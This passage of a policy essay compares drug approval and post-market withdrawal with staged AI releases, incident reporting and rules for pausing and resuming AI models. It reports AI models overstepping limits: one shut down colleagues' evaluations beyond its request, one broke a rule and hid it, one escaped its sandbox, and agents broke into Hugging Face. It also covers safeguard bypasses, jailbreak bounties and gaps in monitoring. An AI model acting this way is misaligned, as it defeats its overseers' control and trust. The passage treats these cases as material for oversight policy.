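A strict five-year limit would also have removed some good drugs. In Tibau's data, a quarter of the 102 successful conversions took longer than 4.8 years, so the limit could have interrupted up to about 25 of them, unless it had made companies hurry. It would have brought forward between 8 and 15 of the 31 withdrawals. The European Union's system is more flexible. Its conditional authorisations last one year, and the company has to apply to renew them. The approval still ends if nobody acts, but regulators can give a promising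 drug more time.

### Limiting who may prescribe

A regulator can also approve a drug only for restricted use. In the United States, some drugs with serious risks come with a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy, a programme that can limit who may prescribe or dispense them. The acne drug isotretinoin causes severe birth defects, so doctors and pharmacies have to register, and patients who could become pregnant need a negative pregnancy test before they get the drug.

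These programmes can be a burden, and they shouldn't outlast the need for them. For years, patients in the United States could get the schizophrenia drug clozapine only if they had regular blood tests, because the drug can cause a dangerous fall in white blood cells. The FDA ended that programme in 2025 after deciding it was no longer necessary, though it still recommends the tests.

AI developers have begun to restrict users in a similar way. OpenAI vets security researchers before giving them access to its more capable cyber models, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). It later planned the same vetting for Astra's most advanced cyber functions. Unlike a drug regulator, the developer of a hosted model can also see how people use it.

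Fine-tuning needs a separate condition, because every customer who fine-tunes a model creates a version that nobody has tested. A developer could limit fine-tuning to vetted customers, screen their training data, and rerun its tests for dangerous capabilities before deploying the new version. The retest is especially important because Davidson and colleagues found that a little extra training can bring large gains in capability.

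### How Anthropic widened access to Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos models went through several stages of access in 2026:

| Start | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Early version of Mythos Preview | Anthropic's staff |
| April 7 | Mythos Preview | About 50 partner organisations |
| June 2 | Mythos Preview | About 150 more, after security checks |
| June 9 | Fable 5, with strong safeguards | The general public |
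| June 9 | Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber safeguards | Existing partners |
| August 21 | Mythos 5 inside a security tool | Business customers, who see only its findings and suggested fixes |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security teams and life scientists |

Before the first stage, Anthropic ran a 24-hour review of whether Mythos Preview might damage the company's systems or act against its interests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes about a dozen sets of tests, including an automated audit and a replay of a week of real coding requests. The reviewers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead.

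Staff then saw a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. In one case, a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation, and it shut down all the similar evaluations that colleagues were running too. In very rare cases, an early version broke a rule and tried to hide it. The review had missed the most worrying behaviour. Anthropic explains that long working sessions are hard to simulate, that a small test group doesn't use a model in enough different ways, and that a 24-hour limit encourages people to look for blatant failures.

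The attempts to hide a violation were also hard to catch in testing because they occurred in fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions. By the rule of three, testers would need at least 300,000 interactions to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Anthropic got this evidence from internal use while it could still change the model's training, and nearly all the incidents involved versions earlier than the one it gave to partners. But the company admits it hadn't known how risky those versions were when it let staff use them.

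The April stage, by contrast, was meant to give defenders time to fix their software before attackers had similar models, and to help Anthropic design safeguards for later releases. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic also scanned open-source software itself and had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. This stage revealed that people could not fix flaws as fast as the model found them, which no test of the model alone would have shown.

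The number of flaws may be too high. Reviewers checked 1,752 findings in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 91% as real, but only 62% as high or critical. VulnCheck, a security company, describes a batch that included three false positives, one harmless bug and only one confirmed vulnerability.

The access restriction in the April stage also had a weakness. Fortune (2026) reported that a group of unauthorised users had been using Mythos Preview since its release, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly did not use it for cyberattacks. Still, anyone deciding how dangerous a limited release can be should allow for some unauthorised access.

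General release produced new evidence within three days. Fable 5 had classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests and pass them to the older, less capable Opus 4.8. At launch, Anthropic disclosed that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, but that AISI had made progress towards one. By June 12 the US government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a narrower way past the safeguards. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic switched off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it couldn't verify users' nationality.

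Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that much weaker models could do everything the bypass had got Fable 5 to do. If so, the bypass was weak evidence about how dangerous Fable 5 itself was. It did show that the safeguards had a gap that earlier testing hadn't closed. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests than before.

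### What trusted users don't find

The partners in April were mostly looking for flaws in their own software. They had little reason to attack the safeguards that would later protect the public version, and those safeguards were new in June anyway. A trusted group can use a model for months without learning much about what an attacker would do with it.

The number of users matters too. Suppose one user in a million would find a serious way past the safeguards in the first month. With 10,000 trusted users, there is a 1% chance that anyone does, but with 100 million users, about 100 people will.

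A developer can partly make up for this by recruiting people to look hard for weaknesses. If each paid attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the same weakness, there is about a 39% chance that at least one of 500 will find it. They should attack the version meant for release, with its safeguards on. After the June shutdown, Anthropic also opened a programme for outside researchers to report ways past Fable 5's safeguards. The August stage reduces the problem differently, by giving customers a suggested fix without letting them instruct the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk.

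Users also come to depend on a product while its approval is still provisional. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A hospital or power company that has built its security around the model would lose a lot if the developer withdrew it. As with Makena, the people who would suffer from withdrawal are easy to identify, so they make a persuasive case for keeping the product available.

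The best way to reduce the cost of switching off a new model is to keep the previous one available. If a customer gets $100 of value a day from the new model and would get $80 from the old one, switching off the new one costs the customer $20 a day instead of $100. Anthropic's other models kept running in June, and Fable 5 already relied on Opus 4.8 for risky requests. The developer could also require customers to test that their systems still work with the older model, since an untested fallback may not be much use.

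The lack of a default is harder to excuse, because the developer can set one when it writes the condition. On June 2, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for general release. A week later it released Fable 5 and called the safeguards robust enough. The last tests may have finished in between, and Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before launch. But Anthropic didn't say in the June 2 announcement which test results would be good enough, or what would make it narrow access again.

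An expiring approval would fill that gap. A developer might approve a model for 200 organisations for 90 days, name the tests and incident reports it expects by then, and return those organisations to the previous model if nobody renews the approval. The period should depend on how quickly the evidence can arrive. *Expediting treatments in the 21st century* suggests that how fast a disease progresses is one reason some accelerated approvals take longer to resolve than others. For an AI model, a month may be long enough to find common failures but too short to find rare ones.

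Renewal can become a formality, especially if the launch team grants it. A developer could prevent this by requiring new evidence for each renewal and having someone outside the team decide. The developer should also allow a short extension when the evidence is late for a good reason, because the five-year rule for drugs would have applied to many that worked.

### Would an FDA for AI help?

Some researchers want a government agency to set these conditions. Under approval regulation, a company may not sell a product until a regulator has accepted its evidence of safety. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes this for the largest AI projects, with one gate before large-scale training and another before deployment. It lists several measures that should come before a regulator starts this work. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, took lessons from the FDA in *Safe before sale*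 (2023). It recommended that developers be required to prove safety and that regulators continue to examine models after release.

Daniel Carpenter, who led the research on FDA deadlines, is more cautious. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell argue that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI poorly. The product is hard to define, nobody can list the possible harms with reliable probabilities, risks can spread between systems, and several companies may share responsibility for the system people use. Carpenter and Ezell think that better tests and experience with other kinds of regulation could make approval more workable. The problem of defining the product has already arisen with Mythos Preview, since AISI tested two versions under that name.

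In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that as training gets cheaper, more people will be able to build powerful models without a licence, and that the rules will mainly protect large companies from competition. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi models strengthen the first point, because an American regulator can't stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights. But frontier models still come from a few companies, and a regulator could reduce the risk from those even if it couldn't reach everyone. The effect on competition would depend partly on whether smaller and less capable models were exempt.

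Accelerated drug approval would be an especially awkward template for AI. It lets seriously ill patients accept uncertainty about a drug that might help them, and they bear most of the risk themselves. Most victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack would not have chosen to accept the risk. The missing evidence also differs, because a confirmatory trial mainly checks whether a drug works, while an AI regulator would be waiting to learn whether a model does harm. An agency could reasonably give early access to hospitals fixing their own software, but it should demand much stronger evidence before letting everyone use the same model without safeguards.

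Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe deployments. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger and that a narrow bypass did not justify a recall. A law could address the first complaint by requiring the government to give its reasons. It would also have to define how serious a bypass must be to justify a recall, and Anthropic and the officials who sent the letter would probably set very different thresholds.

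## What must developers do when new evidence arrives after release?

Two American states have laws on frontier AI. Both require developers to report some serious incidents, but neither requires them to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. The European Union comes closest to requiring withdrawal. Companies promise in their policies to do new assessments in certain circumstances, but mostly leave the next decision to their leaders.

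Whatever the rules, late evidence must go through four steps before it protects anyone. Someone has to notice a possible problem (detection), decide how urgent it looks (triage), work out whether the reasons for approving the product still hold (reassessment), and change how people can use it if they don't (action). With rofecoxib, detection was quick and nearly all of the delay came during reassessment. With Fable 5, all four steps happened within days of the release.

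### How drug regulators find a signal

Drug regulators receive far more reports of side effects than they can investigate one by one, and the reports don't show how many people took each drug. Regulators therefore compare each drug's reports with those for other drugs. One measure, the proportional reporting ratio, is the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular reaction, divided by the same share for all other drugs.

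Say a regulator has 1,000 reports about one drug, of which 20 mention liver failure, and 50,000 reports about all the others, of which 100 mention it. The ratio is

(20/1,000) ÷ (100/50,000) = 0.02 ÷ 0.002 = 10.

If this drug's reports had the same mix as the rest, only 2 of the 1,000 would mention liver failure. A common screening rule flags a drug and a reaction when there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Here the statistic is about 135, so someone should certainly investigate the possible link.

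But a ratio of 10 doesn't mean the drug makes liver failure ten times as likely. The 20 cases might come from 10,000 patients (1 in 500) or from 10 million (1 in 500,000), and the ratio would be the same. The ratio could also be high because doctors are prescribing the drug to people whose livers are already failing, or because a news story prompted doctors to report cases they would otherwise have ignored.

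The ratio also depends on what else people report. If doctors sent in another 4,000 reports about this drug, all of them about rashes, liver failure would make up 20 of 5,000 reports and the ratio would fall from 10 to 2, even though the risk of liver failure would be the same.

A high ratio is therefore a reason to read the 20 reports, check what other medicines those patients were taking, and look for the same pattern in hospital records or a trial. A low ratio doesn't prove a medicine is safe either, especially when doctors easily mistake the harm for ordinary illness and don't report it, as with rofecoxib.

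### Where the signals come from in AI

AI developers can often check a report by running the same prompts on the same model to see whether the behaviour comes back. This is a big advantage over drug regulators, who can't give a patient liver failure again to see whether a drug caused it. One good report may therefore be enough, without any need to count reports, but getting that report is hard.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company might learn of an incident from automated monitoring, its own staff, users, regulators, the press, or reviews of activity on its own platform or elsewhere. For harmful manipulation, the main evidence comes after release. OpenAI thinks that many of the risks in this category, such as influence operations, are best handled through monitoring and other system-wide measures rather than tests before deployment. That seems reasonable, since a persuasive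 message looks much the same whether or not it belongs to a campaign, but it leaves little for a deployment gate to test.

Usage monitoring works only where it is switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes an 11-month gap in which Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were not running on exchanges with contractors. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 risk report and downgraded a verdict from its February report. Regular reports are meant to produce corrections like this one. Still, 11 months is a long time for a safeguard to be off, and the lack of alerts during such a gap can easily be mistaken for a lack of misuse.

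Bug bounties pay outsiders to look for ways past the safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal with an automated system in October, nearly three months early. It compared the system with the bounties it had run on its biological classifiers from April to September. Because an automated system can attack a model before release, it could find some jailbreaks that would otherwise be discovered only afterwards.

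Anthropic judged the comparison itself, though, and a system that finds as many weaknesses as the bounty hunters can still miss some of theirs. If the system finds 30 weaknesses and the bounty hunters find 20, 10 of which the system missed, a company that ended the bounty would leave those 10 for somebody else to discover.

Outside researchers choose their own targets, which is how Amazon's researchers found the bypass in Fable 5. But outside researchers usually see only the public product. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders whose access resembles an employee's. These evaluators might learn of a problem inside the company without waiting for it to publish anything. That would help address GovAI's criticism that Anthropic's risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

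Incident reports are the most direct evidence of harm and the last to arrive, because they come from people who have already seen something go wrong.

These methods are much less useful once people have downloaded a model. The developer has no logs of what they do with it on their own machines. The victim of a cyberattack may not know which model the attacker used, if any, so an incident report may never identify the model. Researchers can study open weights even more freely than a hosted model, but if they find something dangerous, the developer can't fix the downloaded copies. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) leaves open models out of its plan for responding to incidents because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". The developer can still warn defenders and be more careful with the next release.

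### Sorting the alarms

O'Brien and colleagues mention data overload and the difficulty of avoiding both false alarms and missed cases as obstacles to monitoring. Suppose, for illustration, that people have 100 million conversations with a model each day and 100 of them are dangerous. A classifier that catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones will raise about 100,000 alerts a day, of which 99 are real.

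No team can carefully read 100,000 flagged conversations a day. If a second, slower check keeps 95% of the real alerts and 1% of the false ones, about 1,100 remain, 94 of them real, and a team could review those. But the second check helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. The two checks together still miss 6 of the 100 dangerous conversations, and those 6 may well be the worst, because skilled attackers are the most likely to evade monitoring.

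OpenAI staff decide whether an event counts as a safety incident and how severe it is, then notify the right teams. Investigators examine its cause, scope and impact, and OpenAI checks whether any law requires a report.

A developer can reassess a model faster if it has written down in advance what would change its decision. When OpenAI approves a model, it documents why it considers the risks acceptable, along with "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". Investigators can then start by checking whether any of those conditions has occurred. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists limitations that could serve the same purpose, such as the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. To use these as triggers for reassessment, Anthropic would have to specify which observations would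 confirm them.

### What a developer can change after release

O'Brien and colleagues sort the possible responses, which they call deployment corrections, into five kinds:

| Correction | Example |
|---|---|
| User restrictions | Block particular users or groups |
| Frequency limits | Cap the number of outputs per hour |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filter outputs, or shorten the text the model can take in at once |
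| Restrictions on use | Prohibit high-stakes applications |
| Shutdown | Take the model off the market, or destroy it |

A developer can combine measures such as frequency limits and filters to suit the threat. Frequency limits help when the harm depends on volume. If a disinformation campaign needs 10,000 messages a day and each account can produce 100 an hour, the campaign needs at least five accounts, which gives the developer more accounts to detect. A frequency limit doesn't stop a model from giving a weapon design in one answer, so the developer needs a filter for that threat.

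In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company raises the number of prompts that customers can send per hour. Agent software that used to stall after a few minutes becomes practical, and many people adopt it. Journalists then discover that a political group has used such agents to destabilise a small country's government, and other agents turn out to be stealing trade secrets about computer chips. The company's security team sees the news and escalates it. The company restores the old cap for everyone except certain safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, and informs customers and government agencies. It lifts the cap again several months later, after identifying the attackers and adding further restrictions and tracking.

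The company could respond this way because it already had a plan for incidents in which users extend a model's abilities, and a list of customers it shouldn't cut off. The case also shows that an ordinary product decision can work like a post-training enhancement. Raising the cap didn't change the weights, so a gate that reviewed only new models would have missed it.

A company also needs to know who its users are. Otherwise, it may have to choose between cutting off everyone and cutting off no one, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

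Even a well-prepared company has reasons to hesitate. O'Brien and colleagues list reputational and financial harm, legal risks, competition from less cautious rivals, and customers' dependence on the model. Automated systems can also fail faster than people can meet to discuss the failure.

Most of the paper's remedies are steps to take before release. It recommends keeping control over access to the model, including where partners hold the weights, and telling customers in their contracts that the developer may restrict the service. It also recommends a dedicated response team, modelled on the security centres that many companies staff around the clock. These measures make a correction quicker and less disruptive, but they don't make a company willing to carry one out, and the record of drug companies and chief executives suggests that willingness is often harder to achieve.

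A developer can also hold back its next models. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A pause like this keeps the risk from growing but doesn't reduce the risk from models that people already use.

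### What the rules require

Six sets of rules matter most here. Three are company policies: version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026; OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European requirements and keeps alongside its Preparedness Framework; and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The fourth is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

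The other two are state laws. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. In 2026, an amendment replaced the 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act with a substantially different one. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*, and BillTrack50 lists its effective date as January 1, 2027.

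| Rules | What triggers a new assessment | How soon | Who decides | Must the developer withdraw a dangerous model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The calendar; release of a significantly more capable model; a significantly riskier internal model | Every 3–6 months; within 30 days for the internal model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No fixed rule |
| OpenAI | Good reason to think that the case for accepting the risk no longer holds (models covered by EU law) | No fixed deadline, but a check every six months for the most capable models | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | No fixed rule |
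| Google DeepMind | A later version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | No fixed deadline | An internal governance body | No fixed rule |
| EU Code of Practice | Good reason to think that the case for accepting the risk no longer holds | A reasonable time, with six-monthly updates for the most capable models | The developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office | Yes, where that is necessary to make the risk acceptable |
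| California | A new or substantially modified model | By the time of release | The developer | No |
| New York | A new or substantially modified model | By the time of release | The developer | No |

Anthropic's schedule doesn't require a separate analysis between regular risk reports when a public model turns out after release to be more dangerous than anyone thought, which is where late evidence would be most useful. The regular reports don't accompany each new model, and between them Anthropic promises a separate analysis only for a newly released model that is significantly more capable or an internal one that is significantly riskier.

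Anthropic can leave that evidence for its next regular report. Each report covers the situation on a cutoff date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later. Something the company learns the day after a cutoff date might therefore not have to appear in a report for about seven months. The company can act or publish sooner, but it hasn't promised to.

When the report is ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. They then inform the board and the trust that oversees the company. They must explain whether the benefits justify the risks, but the policy doesn't automatically require any action if they conclude that the benefits don't. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing development or deployment to make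 its models safer. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but it doesn't assess whether the resulting decisions were good.

OpenAI's trigger for reassessing a model is better suited to late evidence. If OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe that new facts have materially undermined its case for accepting a model's risks, it carries out a new risk assessment and updates its report as appropriate. Its examples of such facts are further post-training that changes what the model can do, riskier uses or integrations, and a serious incident.

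OpenAI makes three exceptions to the six-monthly check. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. The first exception makes sense only if somebody has recently tested the model with current methods, since outsiders may have found a better way to use the same weights. OpenAI says it "may" run lighter evaluations in such cases, which falls short of a commitment. The second exception saves work on a model that is about to be replaced, but people may keep using the old model long after the new one is released.

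OpenAI also says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level unless further safeguards reduce that risk enough. It doesn't say as plainly what it will do if a new assessment puts an already released model above that level. Under Google DeepMind's framework, which is no firmer, the company may update its safeguards and its safety case (the written argument that a model is safe enough) if monitoring after release shows a need, and a governance body reviews any material changes.

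Under the Code of Practice, a company that has signed it may continue with a model only while the risks are acceptable, and must otherwise restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. The company makes that judgement first. But under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request a restriction, withdrawal or recall, and it can fine a company that doesn't comply. The California and New York laws contain no equivalent power. When the US government wanted Fable 5 restricted, it used export controls.

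The state laws do turn some company promises into legal duties. Both require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, so a company that promises a new assessment within 30 days and misses the date may be breaking the law. This makes the promises more credible, but it may also lead companies to word them more vaguely, because a promise to reassess "as appropriate" is hard to break. A company can also change its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

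New York's penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. The law defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, which is probably less than bad publicity would cost the company.

New York forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model only if the developer hasn't filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers the company's names, address, owners and three contact people. A developer that has met these requirements may keep operating a dangerous model.

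### What counts as an incident

California and New York both require a developer to disclose an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For other critical safety incidents, California allows 15 days and New York allows 72 hours. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents this difference as one of the RAISE Act's main improvements.

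When a reporting period starts may matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose a developer receives a credible warning of an incident on March 1, has good reason to believe it on March 3, and is certain on March 22. New York's 72 hours start when the developer has a reasonable belief, so the report is due by March 6. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. If "discovers" means "becomes certain of", the report isn't due until April 6.

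The more serious limit is the definition, which is nearly the same in both states. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
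- a model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can apply before anybody is hurt. The bypass in Fable 5 would not have qualified. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face that injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage would qualify only if the agents had also deceived their developer in the way described. If researchers showed that cheap fine-tuning gave a released model a dangerous new skill, the developer would have no incident to report until someone had used that skill.

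Europe's Code has a broader definition, under which a serious security breach involving the model, including theft of the weights, counts by itself. The developer must make a first report within two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm, such as harm to health or property.

Both state laws partly make up for their narrow definition with a rule about models in internal use. Every three months, or on another agreed or reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. A regulator could learn of a dangerous capability this way well before it harmed anyone. Neither law has a matching rule for models already on sale. A developer that reassesses one and finds more risk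 than it expected has to send the state a summary only if its own framework promises one. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from public records laws, though California will publish combined, anonymous figures each year from January 2027, and New York from January 2028. Developers that rely on the state will therefore learn about each other's failures late and in little detail.

California may soon require more of developers. In September 2026, two years after vetoing tougher rules, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). On November 18, the state announced its next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

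Newsom had also signed two laws on independent auditing that September, described in Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). One sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. The other creates a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was setting up its own regime before national and international standards were ready.

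The audits will assess the internal controls and processes that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could find out whether a developer carried out the reassessments in its framework, which outsiders can hardly check now. But if the framework never specifies which findings would require taking a model offline, the developer can pass the audit and leave the model running.

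## When may a paused or withdrawn system return to use?

AI developers have written far more about when they would pause a model than about what they must show before it returns (the resumption standard). Drug regulators have let a few withdrawn drugs return. For example, natalizumab (Tysabri), a multiple sclerosis drug, returned under strict conditions after 16 months off the market.

### The return of natalizumab

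In multiple sclerosis, immune cells damage the brain and spinal cord. Natalizumab stops many of these cells from entering the brain from the bloodstream. The FDA approved it in November 2004 based on one-year results from two trials, according to *Risk of Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy in Multiple Sclerosis Patient Treated With Natalizumab*.

The manufacturer withdrew natalizumab about three months later, because patients in the trials had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare and often fatal brain infection. Two of them had multiple sclerosis and were taking natalizumab together with interferon, another drug that acts on the immune system. *Toxicities of Immunosuppressive Treatment of Autoimmune Neurologic Diseases* recounts that a review of everyone treated then found a third patient with PML, who had Crohn's disease and had already taken many immunosuppressants.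 Two of the three patients died.

Natalizumab returned to use in June 2006. By then investigators had examined all the patients who had taken it in trials and found no more cases of PML, and an FDA advisory committee had weighed the danger against the drug's benefit (*Anti-Integrin Therapy for Multiple Sclerosis* describes the review). Under the FDA's conditions, doctors were to prescribe natalizumab on its own for relapsing forms of multiple sclerosis, and the label carried a boxed warning. Doctors and patients also had to enrol in a programme called TOUCH, which informs them about PML.

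The first condition reflected doctors' belief at the time that PML struck only people who had a weakened immune system or were taking a second drug of this kind. All three cases fitted that belief, but three cases are weak evidence. Even if half of all cases were to occur in patients with neither risk factor, there would be a one in eight chance that the first three patients all had at least one. In June 2008 doctors found one of the first cases in a multiple sclerosis patient who was taking natalizumab alone.

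The infection has since affected about 4 in every 1,000 patients treated worldwide. Between 70% and 75% of those infected survive, so roughly 1 treated patient in 1,000 dies of it. Reviewers in 2006 could hardly have predicted this, because one of the main risk factors is taking the drug for more than two years, and few people in the trials can have taken it for that long before the manufacturer stopped the trials.

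Doctors later became much better at telling which patients were at high risk of PML. *Immunological Aspects of Approved MS Therapeutics* puts the risk at under 0.1 per 1,000 for patients who have no antibodies to the virus that causes PML. The risk is up to 23 per 1,000 for patients who have the antibodies, have taken immunosuppressants before and have been on natalizumab for over two years. Most of this knowledge came from following patients after the drug returned to use.

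Returning the drug to use was probably right because it gave patients back an effective treatment, but part of the reasoning was wrong. Surveillance allowed doctors to correct the mistake, and it has to continue because between 8.5% and 10.3% of patients without antibodies acquire them each year. At those rates, 36% to 42% of patients who start in the lowest-risk group will have left it after five years, so doctors are advised to repeat the antibody test every six months. *The TOUCH program and natalizumab* identifies a serious gap in the programme, which is that doctors don't have to report the test results to the manufacturer and some don't test at all.

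### Restoring access to an internal model

OpenAI made several such decisions in the summer of 2026. The first concerned an unreleased model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused internal use after the model got around its sandbox, then built a new monitoring system and restored limited access. It described the decision publicly on July 20, several weeks after restoring access.

The main evidence was a replay test, in which OpenAI reran a small set of situations from internal use where the model had pursued misaligned actions, this time with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of these actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. It also reported no serious circumvention since staff regained access to the model.

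A replay test of known failures is a sensible minimum, because a safeguard that can't stop them is not ready. But passing the test is only weak evidence that the safeguard will stop new failures. If the monitors caught all 20 severe cases in a test set, they could still miss up to about 14% of similar cases, at 95% confidence. Even that estimate assumes the engineers had not tuned the monitors on the same 20 cases. A stronger test would hold back some known cases until the monitors were finished, and add new cases written by people who had not seen the known ones.

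On July 21, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an evaluation of what its models could do in a cyberattack. OpenAI had deliberately switched off its deployment safeguards for that evaluation. The replay test, however good, covered only use with the monitors running, so it did not cover the conditions in which the worst accident happened. A resumption standard needs to list the uses it applies to, including tests.

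### Two reasons to pause

Over the following weeks, OpenAI was dealing with the break-in and with Astra's hacking ability at the same time. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) makes clear that Astra had no part in the break-in.

Agents broke into Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then immediately paused research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly and then reviewed the other paused research case by case.

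OpenAI wanted this time to better isolate its research systems and monitor more of what ran on them. Nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It based this conclusion on a few days of internal tests and on expert opinion. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

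On August 18, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company restarted it on August 28. On September 1 it announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that the safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, with the most advanced cyber functions restricted.

| What OpenAI did | Main cause | When it ended |
|---|---|---|
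| Paused research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | The break-in | Case by case |
| Stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | The break-in | After two weeks |
| Held back its largest reinforcement learning run | The break-in, and later also the Astra finding | August 28 |
| Paused internal Astra work below the new security standard | The Astra finding | As each piece of work met the standard |
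| Monitored all use of tools by Astra | The Astra finding | Continued after release |
| Delayed Astra's release | The Astra finding | September 3 |

The third row is the least certain. On August 18 OpenAI gave both developments as reasons for slowing down, while on September 1 it mainly described the need for safer training environments.

A system paused after an accident needs different evidence to return than one paused because of a dangerous capability. After an accident, a developer can find the fault, repair it and check the repair. A developer can't repair a dangerous capability in this way, at least not without making the model less useful. Astra was presumably at least as good at hacking on September 3 as on August 7, and OpenAI was more certain of its ability by then. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of cyber ability. OpenAI built a new test in case the answers had leaked into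 the training data, and Astra found two previously unknown flaws. Only the protection around the model could therefore justify releasing it.

### The evidence for releasing Astra

OpenAI's main evidence was a comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it had rated High. In tests with prompts designed to get past the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that looked risky.

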